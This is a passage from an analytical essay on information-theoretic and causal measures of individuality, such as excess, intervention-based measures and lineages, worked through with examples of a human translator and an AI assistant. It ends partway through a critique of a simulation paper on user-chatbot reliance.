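| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.397 |

A conversation has a similar rhythm. Two people could measure the same pair and disagree about whether it has any excess if one takes a single message as the time step and the other takes a message and its reply.

Krakauer and colleagues hope that the search for individuals will itself show which time scale is right, but choosing the step with the highest A* does not work here. Over an interval too short for a swap, both members keep what they have, so the pair carries 2 bits, more than at any step in the table, and looks like two strangers. It would be better to report the excess over a range of intervals, and Mediano, Seth and Barrett define it for any time lag.

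The exchange is just as sensitive to memory. The translator surely remembers which book she put down yesterday, and the assistant can keep a log of what it handed over. If we include these memories in their states, each state identifies both books, because the book she gave away is the one now in the queue. Each state is then enough to predict everything by itself. In the exact exchange, the row becomes 2, 2, 2, −2. The excess drops from the highest value in the table of five systems to below the lowest, even though the swap is the same. This version is closer to the case of interest than the one-bit version, since real people remember things and many assistants keep records.

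The same fact provides a way to detect the exchange. The 2014 version of the theory calls a system sufficient when its previous state, S₋, adds nothing to a forecast made from its present state. In the exchange, the translator without a memory is not sufficient, because the book she had yesterday is the one she will have tomorrow. Her previous state adds 1 bit to the forecast, while the pair's previous state adds 0. Krakauer and colleagues derive how the amount added by the previous state changes as a system grows and find that, unlike A*, it can fall as well as rise. It falls only if the present values of the added variables supply some of the information that the system's previous state had added.

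This check works well for several of the small systems. For the strangers, the previous state adds nothing before or after the assistant joins, so there is no reason to unite them. The same is true of the exclusive-or system, where the coin passes nothing back. But a system's past can be useful even if no information leaves the system and returns. A weathervane that follows a slow wind with some error also fails the condition, because yesterday's reading helps to correct today's. Adding the wind to the system removes the failure, even though the weathervane never affects the wind.

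### An upper bound on the excess

What could a positive excess consist of? The chain rule answers this too. First split the pair's total according to what it predicts:

A*(pair) = I(H';H,M) + I(M';H,M|H').

The term about the translator's next state is

I(H';H,M) = I(H';H) + I(H';M|H).

The term about the assistant's next state takes one more step. Information about M' from all three other variables, minus what H' alone provides, is

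I(M';H,M|H') = I(M';M) + I(M';H|M) + I(M';H'|H,M) − I(H';M').

Adding these and subtracting I(H';H) and I(M';M), which are the A* of each part, leaves

excess = I(H';M|H) + I(M';H|M) + I(H';M'|H,M) − I(H';M').

Since the last term is subtracted and cannot be negative, the excess is at most

I(H';M|H) + I(M';H|M) + I(H';M'|H,M).

The excess can be positive only if at least one of three quantities is positive: the transfer entropy from assistant to translator, the transfer entropy from translator to assistant, or the information their next states share that their present states do not predict. The third usually indicates that something outside affected both at the same moment.

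The bound equals stochastic interaction, a measure that Nihat Ay introduced. Mediano, Seth and Barrett show that for a system in a steady state, the bound differs from the excess by exactly the mutual information between the parts. When whole histories replace single present states, the same three terms add up to the mutual information rate, which *Quantifying coupling and causality in dynamic bivariate systems* uses as an overall measure of how strongly two processes are coupled.

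*A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (2015) rejects stochastic interaction as a measure of integration because the simultaneous term can push it above the total information that the system carries forward. Suppose that every night the editor tosses a coin to choose the next book and tells both the translator and the assistant the result. Their present states predict nothing about tomorrow's, so A*(pair) is 0, but the bound is 1 bit because their states tomorrow will always match. The excess is 0, as it should be.

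The result is worse if the editor's coin instead decides whether both switch books or both stay where they are. Neither can then predict its own next book, but if they are on the same book today they will be on the same book tomorrow, and if they are on different books they will stay on different ones. The pair therefore carries 1 bit of information from today to tomorrow, none of which is in either part alone.

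| System | I(H';M\|H) | I(M';H\|M) | I(H';M'\|H,M) | I(H';M') | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copyist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Common driver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Editor's coin picks the book for both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Editor's coin makes both switch or stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

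In the last row, the excess is 1 bit even though the translator and the assistant never communicate. An observer who records the coin would see that it fully determines what each of them does, and would calculate no excess. A positive excess is therefore evidence that the two communicate only if we can rule out an outside influence acting on both at once. This is difficult for people and AI systems, because a news story or a change in a shared document can reach both at the same time.

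*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with the same preserved parity to an exclusive-or system and to a system in which one part copies the other's random bit. All three have an excess of 1 bit. For the translator, that excess could mean that she follows orders, that she combines advice with her own state, or that an editor moves both of them in step.

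### Putting a price on size

The penalty that Krakauer and colleagues call for could take many forms. The simplest is to subtract a fixed amount c for every bit that the system can hold. The translator among strangers then scores 1 − c, and the pair of strangers scores 2 − 2c. The pair scores higher if c is below 1, but if c is above 1, both scores are negative and it would be better to have no system at all. The same problem arises whenever two things are independent. Their A* values add up and so do their sizes, so a proportional penalty scores each of them separately and can't show whether they belong together.

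A proportional penalty does remove copies, because the copyist's pair scores 1 − 2c, less than the 1 − c that either member scores alone. But the translator scores the same as her notes, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping her over the notes.

A penalty that grows faster than size can separate strangers. If the penalty is 0.4 times the square of the number of bits, one stranger scores 0.6 and the pair scores 0.4, so they stay apart. The exchange scores 0.4 as a pair and −0.4 for each member, so it stays together. But the same penalty rules out anything large. Ten people in a ring, each of whom takes over the next one's bit at every step, are as tightly connected as the exchange, but the ring scores 10 − 40 = −30. No smaller part of it has a positive score either, so the ring contains no individual under a penalty tuned to pairs of bits.

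Doubrovinski's theory uses a size condition instead of a penalty. A region qualifies only if it is close in size to the smallest one that still contains the information in an earlier pattern. Someone still has to choose how close the sizes must be and how much of the information may be missing. Doubrovinski then proves that size and information are not enough to identify an individual. In the system used for the proof, each cell becomes 1 if the sum of its four neighbours is odd and 0 if it is even. Any pattern splits into four fronts that move off in different directions, and each front contains enough information to reconstruct the original. Half of the eastern front and the opposite half of the western front together also contain enough information, and they are exactly as large as one front. Doubrovinski calls such a combination a chimera.

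The translator's glossary could produce a chimera. If she knows all of it by heart and the assistant has a complete copy, the first half in her memory and the second half in the assistant's file are together as small and as informative as either full version. Nobody would call this combination an individual. Doubrovinski excludes chimeras by requiring that a region be connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two parts that are unable to affect each other within one step.

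### Normalising

Another response is to divide A* by its maximum, the entropy of the next state, since Krakauer and colleagues look for transmission that is close to maximal. This ratio does not automatically grow with size, but it is 1 for the pair in four of the five small systems, including the strangers. It is lower only in the exclusive-or system, where the pair has 0.5 although its parts have 0.

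For independent parts, the ratio of the whole is the average of the parts' ratios, weighted by their entropies. If one stranger keeps a bit perfectly and another carries 0.531 of 1 bit, their combined ratio is 0.766. Adding a less predictable part lowers the ratio, so the search would select the single most predictable variable. Normalising prevents the system from growing to include the whole town, but it can shrink the system to one bit.

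Mediano, Seth and Barrett describe a different use of normalising. Some versions of integrated information theory divide the excess by the entropy of the smaller part before comparing ways of splitting a system. The entropy of the smaller part limits how much information two parts can share, so without a correction, a search for the weakest link tends to pick a split with one tiny part. This would matter for a person and an AI system with very different amounts of storage. The division makes splits easier to compare, but it does not correct a negative excess.

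### When a negative excess hides cooperation

Of the three remedies, only the excess gives the strangers 0 and the exchange a positive value without tuning. Its main defect is that it subtracts shared information. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) shows that, for two sources predicting one target, the corresponding difference equals synergy minus redundancy. If there is one bit of each, the difference is zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that neither is present.

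This can happen to the translator and the assistant under the exclusive-or rule, in which the assistant's coin decides whether she switches books, if both also have a record of her target language. That language never changes for her but differs between pairs. Each part carries 1 bit, the language. The pair carries 2 bits, the language and the combination of book and coin. The row is 1, 1, 2, 0, the same as for the strangers. So a zero excess is not evidence that two systems are separate, and the same caution applies to a negative excess. Mediano, Seth and Barrett treat a positive value as sufficient to show that the whole predicts better than its parts, but do not treat a zero or negative value as showing the opposite.

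Redundancy of this kind is common. In a model that both groups of researchers use, two variables each take 0.4 times the sum of their previous values, plus random noise. The pair carries 0.74 bits per step however strongly the two noises are correlated. With independent noise, the excess is 0.12 bits. It falls to zero at a correlation of about 0.15 and to −0.29 at 0.5, and it approaches −0.74 as the noises become identical. The variables influence each other equally strongly in all these cases.

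Mediano and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of human brain activity. As they increased the coupling between regions, the average excess for pairs of regions became sharply negative near the setting where earlier work had found that the simulation best matched people who were awake. Taking a negative excess to mean that parts do not belong together would therefore favor splitting up a waking brain.

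They propose a revised measure that adds the redundancy back. In its simplest form, it adds the smallest of four quantities, which are the amounts of information each part's present state carries about its own next state and about the other's. For the copyist and the common driver, the revised value is 0. For the noisy exchange in which both parties remember what they sent, the excess is −0.640 bits and the revised value is 0.422 bits. That equals the sum of the two transfer entropies, so here the correction recovers the information flow between the parties that redundancy had hidden.

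The formula can also give a wrong answer. Suppose that the translator and the assistant each keep one private bit and exchange another. All four bits are independent, so there is no redundancy to add back, and the excess of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 is already correct. But each part's present state carries 1 bit of information about its own future and 1 bit about the other's, so the formula adds 1 and gives 3, which is more than the 2 bits that pass between them. The error comes from treating equal amounts of information as the same information, which critics also objected to in the original method of decomposition. Mediano and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several definitions of redundancy. They found good agreement when they did this for their own results, which is reassuring for those data but does not show which definition is right for a human and an AI system.

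Choosing another measure of integration would not remove the difficulty. Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on networks of eight units and found that no two agreed consistently.

### A boundary inside the translator

The excess also has no natural scale. If the translator and the assistant each keep 1,000 private bits and send each other one, the excess is 2 bits, the same as in the pure exchange, even though 2,000 of the 2,002 bits the pair carries would remain if the two were completely separated. Two colleagues who trade a few messages would also have a positive excess. The size of the excess relative to everything else the parts carry must matter, but neither the theory of individuality nor the formula for the excess sets a ratio at which two things become one.

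All of these calculations also assume that the line to test runs between the person and the machine. Suppose the translator has two bits, one for her native language and one for the book she is working on. The language never changes, and the book goes back and forth between her and the assistant as in the exchange. The whole system carries 3 bits, and splitting it into translator and assistant gives an excess of 2. Splitting off her native language instead gives an excess of 3 − 1 − 2 = 0.

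Integrated information theory uses the split with the least excess, which here puts one part of the translator on one side and another part of her, along with the assistant, on the other. The tightly connected unit is her current book and the assistant's queue. The figures would be different for real people, because a person's native language affects almost everything she writes. Still, a boundary based on information flow may divide a single human being.

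## Whether the pair causes its own future or only correlates with it

A weathervane has a high A* if the wind changes direction only occasionally, although the vane does nothing to hold its position. Its present direction predicts its next one without causing it. The same could be true of a human and an AI system whose only connection is a shared deadline.

### The case for a causal measure

Bourrat starts from the definition's claim that an individual "propagates" information, and takes this to mean that the aggregate's earlier states help to cause its later ones. If outside factors rebuild a thing at every step and it cannot change its own future, it is merely a "reconstructed entity". Bourrat draws this from a minimal idea of the individual in evolutionary theory and expects Krakauer and colleagues to agree.

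Mutual information measures only dependence between two variables, and an environment that acts on a system at every step can create that dependence by itself. Suppose each translator is permanently contracted to work on one of two books, with half of the translators on each. A translator's present book then predicts tomorrow's perfectly, so A* is 1. Knowing her contract adds nothing to that prediction, so nC is 0. These are the scores of a perfect organismal individual. But her present book has no effect on tomorrow's. If she switched to the other book this afternoon, she would still be back on the contracted one tomorrow.

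If propagation is causal, A* fails to measure it. Bourrat rejects nC for a simpler reason. nC describes how the environment bears on the system, while the definition is about the system over time.

Bourrat uses the same reasoning against treating A*, A and nC as measures of three kinds of individual. Bourrat accepts that different concepts of individuality can serve different purposes. But Krakauer and colleagues derive all three measures from one statement about what an individual is, so we can ask how well each matches that statement. A matches it best in their basic model, and correctly gives the translator under contract a score of 0. Bourrat still wants to replace A, because it too measures only association. Krakauer and colleagues explicitly give each measure its own type of individual, so defending the three as partial indicators of a single concept would depart from their account.

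Most of this depends on reading "propagate" causally. Krakauer and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and call their definition operational, which leaves room for a purely predictive reading. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses that reading for simulated ecosystems. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and adding anything to it makes the prediction worse.

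The causal reading still fits the original theory better. Krakauer and colleagues describe mutual information as what a sender transmits to a receiver, assuming that all structure in the receiver comes from the sender. The contract violates that assumption. Under the causal reading, however, the visitors they imagine on an unfamiliar planet could no longer find individuals by measurement alone, and would usually have to interfere with what they found.

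### Setting a state instead of observing it

Bourrat relies on the interventionist account of causation, which Judea Pearl and James Woodward developed. On this account, X is a cause of Y if intervening on X changes Y. An intervention changes the value of X without changing anything else that could affect Y. A hat marks a variable set by intervention, so p(y|x) is the chance of y when X happens to be x, and p(y|x̂) is the chance of y when someone sets X to x. Under the contracts, a translator whom we observe on the first book will certainly be on it tomorrow. If we instead pick a translator at random and put her on the first book, the chance that she will be on it tomorrow is only one half.

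Bourrat's measure, causal individuality, is the mutual information between the next state and a present state that someone has set:

Â = I(S';Ŝ) = Σ q(s) p(s'|ŝ) log₂ [ p(s'|ŝ) / p(s') ], where p(s') = Σ q(s) p(s'|ŝ).

q(s) is how often the experimenter chooses state s. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives a formula of this form and notes that removing the hats turns it into ordinary mutual information. So Â is A* calculated from an experiment instead of observations.

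The experimenter has to choose the distribution q, and the choice affects the answer. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues showed in *Measuring causal specificity* that the specificity of a cause's control over its effect is not well defined without such a distribution. Bourrat allows a uniform distribution, the one found in the population, or one that covers a normal range of values.

The translator who only ever has one book has an A* of zero because nothing about her varies. With a uniform q, we give her each of two books half the time. If she would keep whichever book we gave her, Â is 1, and if she would go back to her usual one, Â is 0. So an intervention can show whether an unchanging thing maintains itself or something else holds it in place. If we give her the unfamiliar book only a tenth of the time and she would keep whichever book she got, Â is 0.469. If q matches her actual history,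 Â is 0 whether she would keep the book or go back.

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) notes that a uniform q makes the measure depend only on the mechanism. For a real person, though, a uniform q would give most of the weight to states that never occur. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) compromises by keeping each variable's usual distribution and breaking only the correlation between variables. For a human and an AI system, this would mean randomly pairing the person's ordinary states with the assistant's.

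### The small systems under intervention

We recalculate the five one-bit systems from the previous section, setting the translator's bit and the assistant's bit independently and uniformly. The table adds a case where an editor's coin flip determines whether both switch books or both stay. Causal excess is Â(pair) − Â(H) − Â(M). The last column repeats the excess calculated from observations.

| System | Â(H) | Â(M) | Â(pair) | Causal excess | Observed excess |
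|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copyist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Common driver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Editor's coin makes both switch or stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The copyist and the common driver had identical rows before, but now they differ. The copyist's notes score 0 because her book will overwrite whatever we write in them by tomorrow. Under the common driver everything scores 0, since both parties go back to the contract. The negative values have also disappeared because we set the two states independently. Neither state then contains information about the other, so the calculation no longer subtracts the same information twice and the excess cannot fall below zero.

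The exclusive-or system has a causal excess of 1 although the influence runs only from the assistant's coin to the translator, so causal excess does not require influence in both directions. The last row shows that it does not require any influence between the two. Our intervention breaks the link between their present states, but the editor's coin still acts on both at the next step and preserves whether they match.

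A causal excess of zero doesn't prove that the two parties are separate either. The copyist's translator completely determines the notes, yet the excess is still 0. Changing one party and watching the other is a better way to find out whether one affects the other.

### Averaging before or after measuring

Bourrat argues that in the basic model of one system and one environment, Â corresponds to A. The reasoning uses an adjustment formula, which calculates the effect of an intervention from observations alone. The environment's present state is the only thing in the model that could create a misleading link between S and S', so we correct for it:

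p(s'|ŝ) = Σ p(e) p(s'|s,e), summing over e.

Bourrat concludes that conditioning on E gives I(S';S|E), which is A. The exclusive-or rule is a counterexample. If the editor tosses a fair coin and the translator switches books on heads, the formula gives each book a chance of one half tomorrow, whichever book we set today, so Â is 0, but A is 1.

The formula mixes the nights with heads and the nights with tails into one table of probabilities, and Â is the information in that mixture. A is the average of the information measured separately for heads and for tails. Her present book determines the next one every night, but in opposite ways for heads and tails, so mixing the nights cancels the effect.

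A can also be too low. If a calendar always shows the translator's current book, A is 0 even when the calendar has no effect on her, while Â is 0.531 with the usual 10 per cent chance of a switch. The adjustment formula requires data on what happens when the book and the calendar disagree, but they never do. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* notes that the formula works only if the observations include all the relevant combinations.

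Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, a preprint of a paper published in 2008, defined a measure that avoids both problems. They set the background to one value, measure how much the source affects the target, repeat this for every background value and then average, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also sets out:

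I(S→S'|Ê) = Σ p(e) I(S→S'|ê), summing over e.

If they set no background, information flow has the same form as Â. This table compares the measures for the translator alone.

| How tomorrow's book comes about | A* | A | Â | Flow with E set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps today's book, with a 10 per cent chance of switching | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| The same, and a calendar always shows today's book | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
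| A permanent contract fixes her book | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her editor tosses a coin, and heads means that she switches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She writes today's book in a calendar and follows the calendar tomorrow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Â differs from A* only in the contract example, and the flow differs from A only in the example of the calendar that has no effect. So Â is better understood as the causal version of A*, and the flow with the environment set is the causal version of A. When the experimenter sets S independently of E and uses the same distribution for both measures, the flow exceeds Â by I(S;E|S'), which is 1 bit for the editor's coin.

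In the last row, the translator's present book affects tomorrow's only through the calendar, so setting the calendar by hand makes the flow 0. Bourrat discusses a similar model, in which the system can change part of its environment within a time step. Bourrat agrees that Â and A differ in that model, and recommends not conditioning on the part of the environment that carries the system's own influence.

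Both causal measures are defensible. One gives the total effect of the present state under typical conditions, and the other gives its direct effect when conditions are fixed. Bourrat wanted a single measure of individuality, but even on a causal reading there are at least two. *Autonomy* had already reported a related difficulty. Knowing which variables influence which resolves much of the ambiguity about what caused a regularity, but when a system and its environment interact synergistically, neither one alone is the cause.

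The same choice affects the excess of a pair, because the assistant is part of the translator's background when we measure her alone. If we hold each party's state fixed while measuring the other, the translator scores 1 in the exclusive-or system, the assistant 0 and the pair 1. The exchange still has an excess of 2, but the excess of the exclusive-or system falls to 0, which seems a better result for a coin that retains nothing. But if both parties choose tomorrow's book according to whether their books match today, this method gives an excess of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while the simpler method gives 1.

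### What a settled routine conceals

Steady exchange between two systems can be hard to detect from a record of their states. Ay and Polani describe two systems that are always in opposite states and both flip at every step. In one version, each system copies the other's state, and in the other, each flips independently. Both versions produce identical records and zero transfer entropy, because each system's own past already predicts its next state. The information flow from one system to the other is 1 bit when they copy each other and 0 when they do not.

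Suppose the translator drafts one book while the assistant checks the other, and they swap books every evening. She might be choosing whichever book the assistant has just finished, or she might be alternating regardless of what it does. To find out, we can move the assistant to the book she is drafting today. Tomorrow she will draft the same book again if she follows the assistant, or the other book if she alternates.

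This also helps with the version of the exchange in which both parties remember what they handed over, where the observed excess was −2. If we set all four bits independently, each party scores 1 and the pair scores 2, so the causal excess is 0. The flow is still 1 bit in each direction, as it was without the memories. The direct effects are therefore a more reliable guide here than either the observed or the causal excess.

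*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* found a similar contrast in a cellular automaton called rule 54. Its regular background consists of cells that repeat a four-step cycle, which no cell could produce without its neighbours. Transfer entropy was close to zero there, but information flow was about as strong as around the patterns that move across the grid. Over the whole grid, information flow from one cell to the next averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 when the calculation also conditioned on the cell's other neighbour. Low transfer entropy between a person and an AI system could therefore mean that they have no effect on each other or that they depend on each other in a very regular way.

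Duplicated information creates a related problem. Suppose the translator's memory and the assistant's notes always contain the same choice between two spellings. If she relies only on her memory, the flow from memory to text, with the notes held fixed, is 1 bit, and the flow from the notes is 0. If instead she would choose at random whenever the two disagreed, both flows are 0.31 bits. Nobody could tell these two translators apart as long as memory and notes agreed. This example adapts another pair of systems from Ay and Polani.

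*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) offers an alternative that works with the observed distribution. It treats states of a variable as the same if the mechanism responds to them identically. A calendar that has no effect then contributes zero bits, and the translator contributes all 0.531 bits, whichever we count first. But the method requires knowing the mechanism, and for the exclusive-or rule it still assigns the whole bit to whichever source we count second.

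### Following an individual whose parts change

All of these measures need a list of variables that stays the same from one step to the next. Doubrovinski's theory instead traces regions of a cellular automaton through time. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the theory's definitions and proved its results under Doubrovinski's direction.

The theory's central concept is a lineage, a sequence of regions with one for each time step. A lineage must be continuous, meaning that a program of at most k bits can produce each region's contents from those of the previous region, and another such program can do the reverse. It must also have integrity. If we overwrite an earlier region with arbitrary contents, a program of at most k bits must be able to recover what we wrote from the contents of the later region, for at least three quarters of the possible contents we could write.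 Another short program must be able to locate the later region.

Doubrovinski proves that neither information nor intervention is enough alone. The proof that information is not enough uses cells that hold two bits each. Two distant groups of cells have the same pattern in their first bits, and the second bits are all 0. One rule leaves every cell unchanged. A second rule keeps the first bits in place and moves all the second bits one cell to the right at every step. Since the bits that move are all 0, both rules produce the same history, and any measure calculated from that history has the same value for both. But if we overwrite the left-hand group with random bits, half of those bits eventually reach the right-hand group under the second rule, and none do under the first.

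The other half of the proof compares two rules for moving a pattern across the grid. One rule moves each cell's contents intact, and the other first reduces them to a single bit that records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For a suitable starting pattern, both rules produce the same history, and the same interventions make a difference in the same places. But the second rule destroys most of the information that an intervention writes. We therefore need to know how much information gets through, not only that one thing affects another.

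The integrity condition tests whether a change remains recoverable. Doubrovinski shows that this test is equivalent, up to a constant, to counting how many interventions lead to the same result. The condition is therefore a version of Ay and Polani's information flow for a single fixed background. The continuity condition has no such equivalent because it depends on the contents of one particular history.

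The theory can also use interventions to determine whether exact copies are one individual or two. Comparing their contents can't settle this, because the contents are identical. They are two if changing one doesn't affect the other. By this standard, two assistants that run the same model with the same notes are separate individuals as long as editing one doesn't change the other.

Individuals can also divide and merge. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, a crew replaces a ship's planks one by one, and someone builds a second ship from the old planks. A change made to the ship before the work starts can affect both later ships. A change made to either ship afterwards affects only that ship, so one individual has become two. Doubrovinski holds that there is no further answer to which ship is the original. Two individuals merge if changes to one begin to affect the other, and they can separate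 again.

The range of thresholds k over which a division remains visible measures the degree of individuality. In the automaton where every pattern splits into four fronts, a square pattern with sides of q cells has become four individuals by step q, and the division remains visible for thresholds spanning about q² bits.

This gives some sense of scale to a case where the excess worked badly, in which the translator and the assistant each keep 1,000 private bits and exchange one. If we take the whole translator and the whole assistant as the regions, they remain two individuals for thresholds from a few bits to nearly 1,000, because almost nothing we write into one can be recovered from the other.

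### When a successor replaces the AI model

Doubrovinski objects that Krakauer and colleagues cannot follow an individual whose make-up changes, because their candidate individuals are fixed sets of variables. This matters in practice for a person and an AI system, because the developer might replace the assistant's model overnight but keep the notes.

If the assistant's state includes the model's internal parameters, the old parameters may predict little about the new ones, which come from the developer and therefore from E. The pair's past then predicts less of its future, and nC is high for that night, even if the translator notices no difference in the morning. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that the parameters are the wrong variables, and that a coarser one, such as "how the assistant translates this author", might stay the same. That is a fair reply, but whether the individual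 persists then depends on the analyst's choice of variables, and not on the measures alone.

A lineage that includes the parameters would also break, because the program for that step would have to supply the whole new model. If the developer changed only a few parameters each night, every step could be small enough. But the integrity condition applies between any two times, however far apart, so changes to the old model would also have to be recoverable after the last update. A successor trained from scratch would not meet that condition.

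For the same reason, the theory has more trouble with replacement than the ship example suggests. Doubrovinski lists complete turnover of contents among the cases the theory handles, but turnover preserves a lineage only if the replacements reproduce what they replace. If the new planks carry no trace of changes someone made to the old ones, those changes eventually can't be recovered from the repaired ship.

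The translator and the notes can still form a lineage without the model. If someone edited the notes before the replacement, the edit remains afterwards and can affect her work. On this account, the translator and her notes survive the replacement together, and the model is part of their environment.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) describes an object whose offspring inherit changes to its code but not changes to its machine, because the code builds a new machine each time. The assistant's notes and model resemble this code and machine, since changes to the notes survive when the model is replaced and changes to the old model do not. But the developer, not the notes, builds the new model.

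### Intervening on a real pair

Doubrovinski's definitions apply to automata whose rules are fully known, so testing a person and an AI system requires a different kind of experiment. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that an action counts as an intervention on a variable only if it changes that variable in the intended way and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. Changing one glossary entry in the assistant's notes could meet this standard. But if the translator notices the change and stops trusting the notes, the way her work depends on them has changed too, and the experiment no longer measures the original relationship.

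Another option is to swap the notes of different translators, which keeps the notes realistic and breaks only the match between each translator and her own notes. *Semantic information, agency, & physics* (2018) uses interventions like this, scrambling the correlations between a system and its environment to find out which information the system needs to maintain its existence. If the translators worked exactly as before after the swap, the match between person and notes was not contributing to what they did next.

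Substituting another AI model is less straightforward because it changes the rule that produces the system's next state, whereas Â requires us to change the state and keep the rule. The substitution counts as setting the assistant's state only if the model's identity is one of the state's variables.

The five small systems show what such experiments could reveal. The table gives the effect of switching one bit on a single day, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

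| System | Switching the assistant's bit | Switching the translator's bit |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | The change stays with the assistant | The change stays with her |
| Exchange | It moves to her the next day, then back | It moves to the assistant the next day, then back |
| Copyist | It disappears the next day | It stays with her and also appears in the notes |
| Common driver | It disappears the next day | It disappears the next day |
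| Exclusive-or | It moves to her the next day and stays there | It stays with her |

The assistant's bit is usually easier to change, but changing it does not distinguish the copyist from the common driver. To do that, we have to change the translator, which is much harder. An editor could assign her a book at random, but she would still remember yesterday's book and know that somebody had reassigned her. Nobody can set a person's habits or beliefs to a chosen value without changing anything else about her. Bourrat regards every intervention as an idealisation, which randomised trials and tightly controlled experiments come closest to matching.

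Gong and Zhu (2019), in *Info Intervention*, suggest intervening on the information that enters or leaves a mechanism when nobody can manipulate a variable directly. Here, we could alter the translator's message on its way to the assistant so that it names the other book. The copyist's notes would change, but the common driver's notes would not, because they never depended on her messages. This distinguishes the two systems without setting her state, although it tests only the influence that passes through her messages.

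A developer can save the assistant's state, run it, then restore it and run it again with only one note changed. No one can rerun a person's morning, so experiments on the translator have to average over many mornings, and averages can hide effects, as the exclusive-or rule showed. If she follows the assistant's suggestion when she is rested and does the opposite when she is rushed, and both kinds of morning are equally common, a trial that doesn't record which kind each morning was will show no effect.

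## The simulation that found a human and a chatbot to be one individual

A simulation avoids most of the difficulties of experimenting on a real pair, because the researcher knows every probability and can set any state. In a refereed paper at the 2025 International Conference on Artificial Life, Hu-Bolz and Stovold concluded from a simulation that their modelled user and chatbot can form one individual in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues. The program contains no language model, although ChatGPT is in the paper's title. The user, the machine and the environment are each a single bit.

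### A story of growing reliance

The paper starts with a story in three stages. In the first, a person works on a task in a physical setting (the environment) and occasionally asks the machine a question. Finding an answer in the environment takes mental effort, while asking the machine takes little effort but is less likely to produce a good answer. The machine gets information about the environment only through the person's prompts.

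In the second stage, the machine has learned enough about the person to tailor its replies, and the person asks it more often. The person then gets less practice with the environment, finds it harder to use, and goes back to the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this a vicious cycle. The replies also seem increasingly plausible, but the person can check them only by consulting the environment.

By the third stage, the person uses the machine for daily tasks and adapts prompts to get better replies. Hu-Bolz and Stovold now consider the two inseparable. They describe a pattern characteristic of a parasitic relationship, in which the machine gains information while the person loses the ability to work effectively without the machine. The translator would reach this stage if she stopped checking terms with her editor and dictionaries and then found it hard to start again.

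### One learner and three bits

The model is a stochastic game, in which the players' moves change the chances of what happens next. The user's bit, s, is 1 for good knowledge of the task and 0 for little or none. The machine's bit, m, is 1 for a strong foundation model (the large general-purpose model behind a chatbot) and 0 for a weak one. The environment's bit, e, is 1 if the environment is complex and 0 if it is simple. In each round, the user sends one of two prompts, r = 0 or r = 1, and the machine returns a reply, o, that depends on m and r. In the simpler version of the model, the chance that the user has good knowledge in the next round is

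p(s' = 1 | s, o, e) = σ(ω₀ + ω_s s + o(ω_a r + ω_m m) + ω_e e + γ_s s o),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is the logistic function that Krakauer and colleagues used for their own two-unit model, but with states 0 and 1 instead. Each ω sets the strength of one influence, and γ_s adds an effect that depends on the user's knowledge and the reply together. In the full model, the machine and the environment have logistic rules of the same kind. The machine's next state depends on its present state and the prompt, but not directly on the environment.

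The user uses Q-learning to learn which prompt to send. This method estimates the long-term reward for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every attempt. A softmax rule turns these estimates into probabilities, so the user's choice favours the prompt with the higher estimate but stays partly random.

Although Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe a three-player game, only the user has a payoff and learns. The weights that determine how strongly the machine affects the user stay fixed during a run, and the user cannot choose to consult the environment instead. The vicious cycle therefore cannot occur in the model. The researchers set how much the user relies on the machine, and the simulation shows how such a pair behaves.

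They used five configurations and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their weights are as follows.

| Influence | Simple | High coupling | Low coupling | High coupling, dynamic environment | High coupling, stable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's state on the user | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompt on the user | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Machine on the user | −1 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
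| Environment on the user | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Machine's state on the machine | – | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt on the machine | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Prompt on the environment | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| User on the environment | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Environment's state on the environment | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last two columns differ only in how strongly the machine responds to prompts. According to the text, the stable machine has low sensitivity to prompts, but its value in the table is 5, the highest, while the value for the machine in the dynamic environment is 0. Swapping the two columns would fit the description better. The full model's printed rule for the user also omits the machine weight listed in the table, so under that rule the machine affects the user only through the reply. These may be printing errors, but they make it hard to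 tell which machine produced which result.

### What happened in the runs

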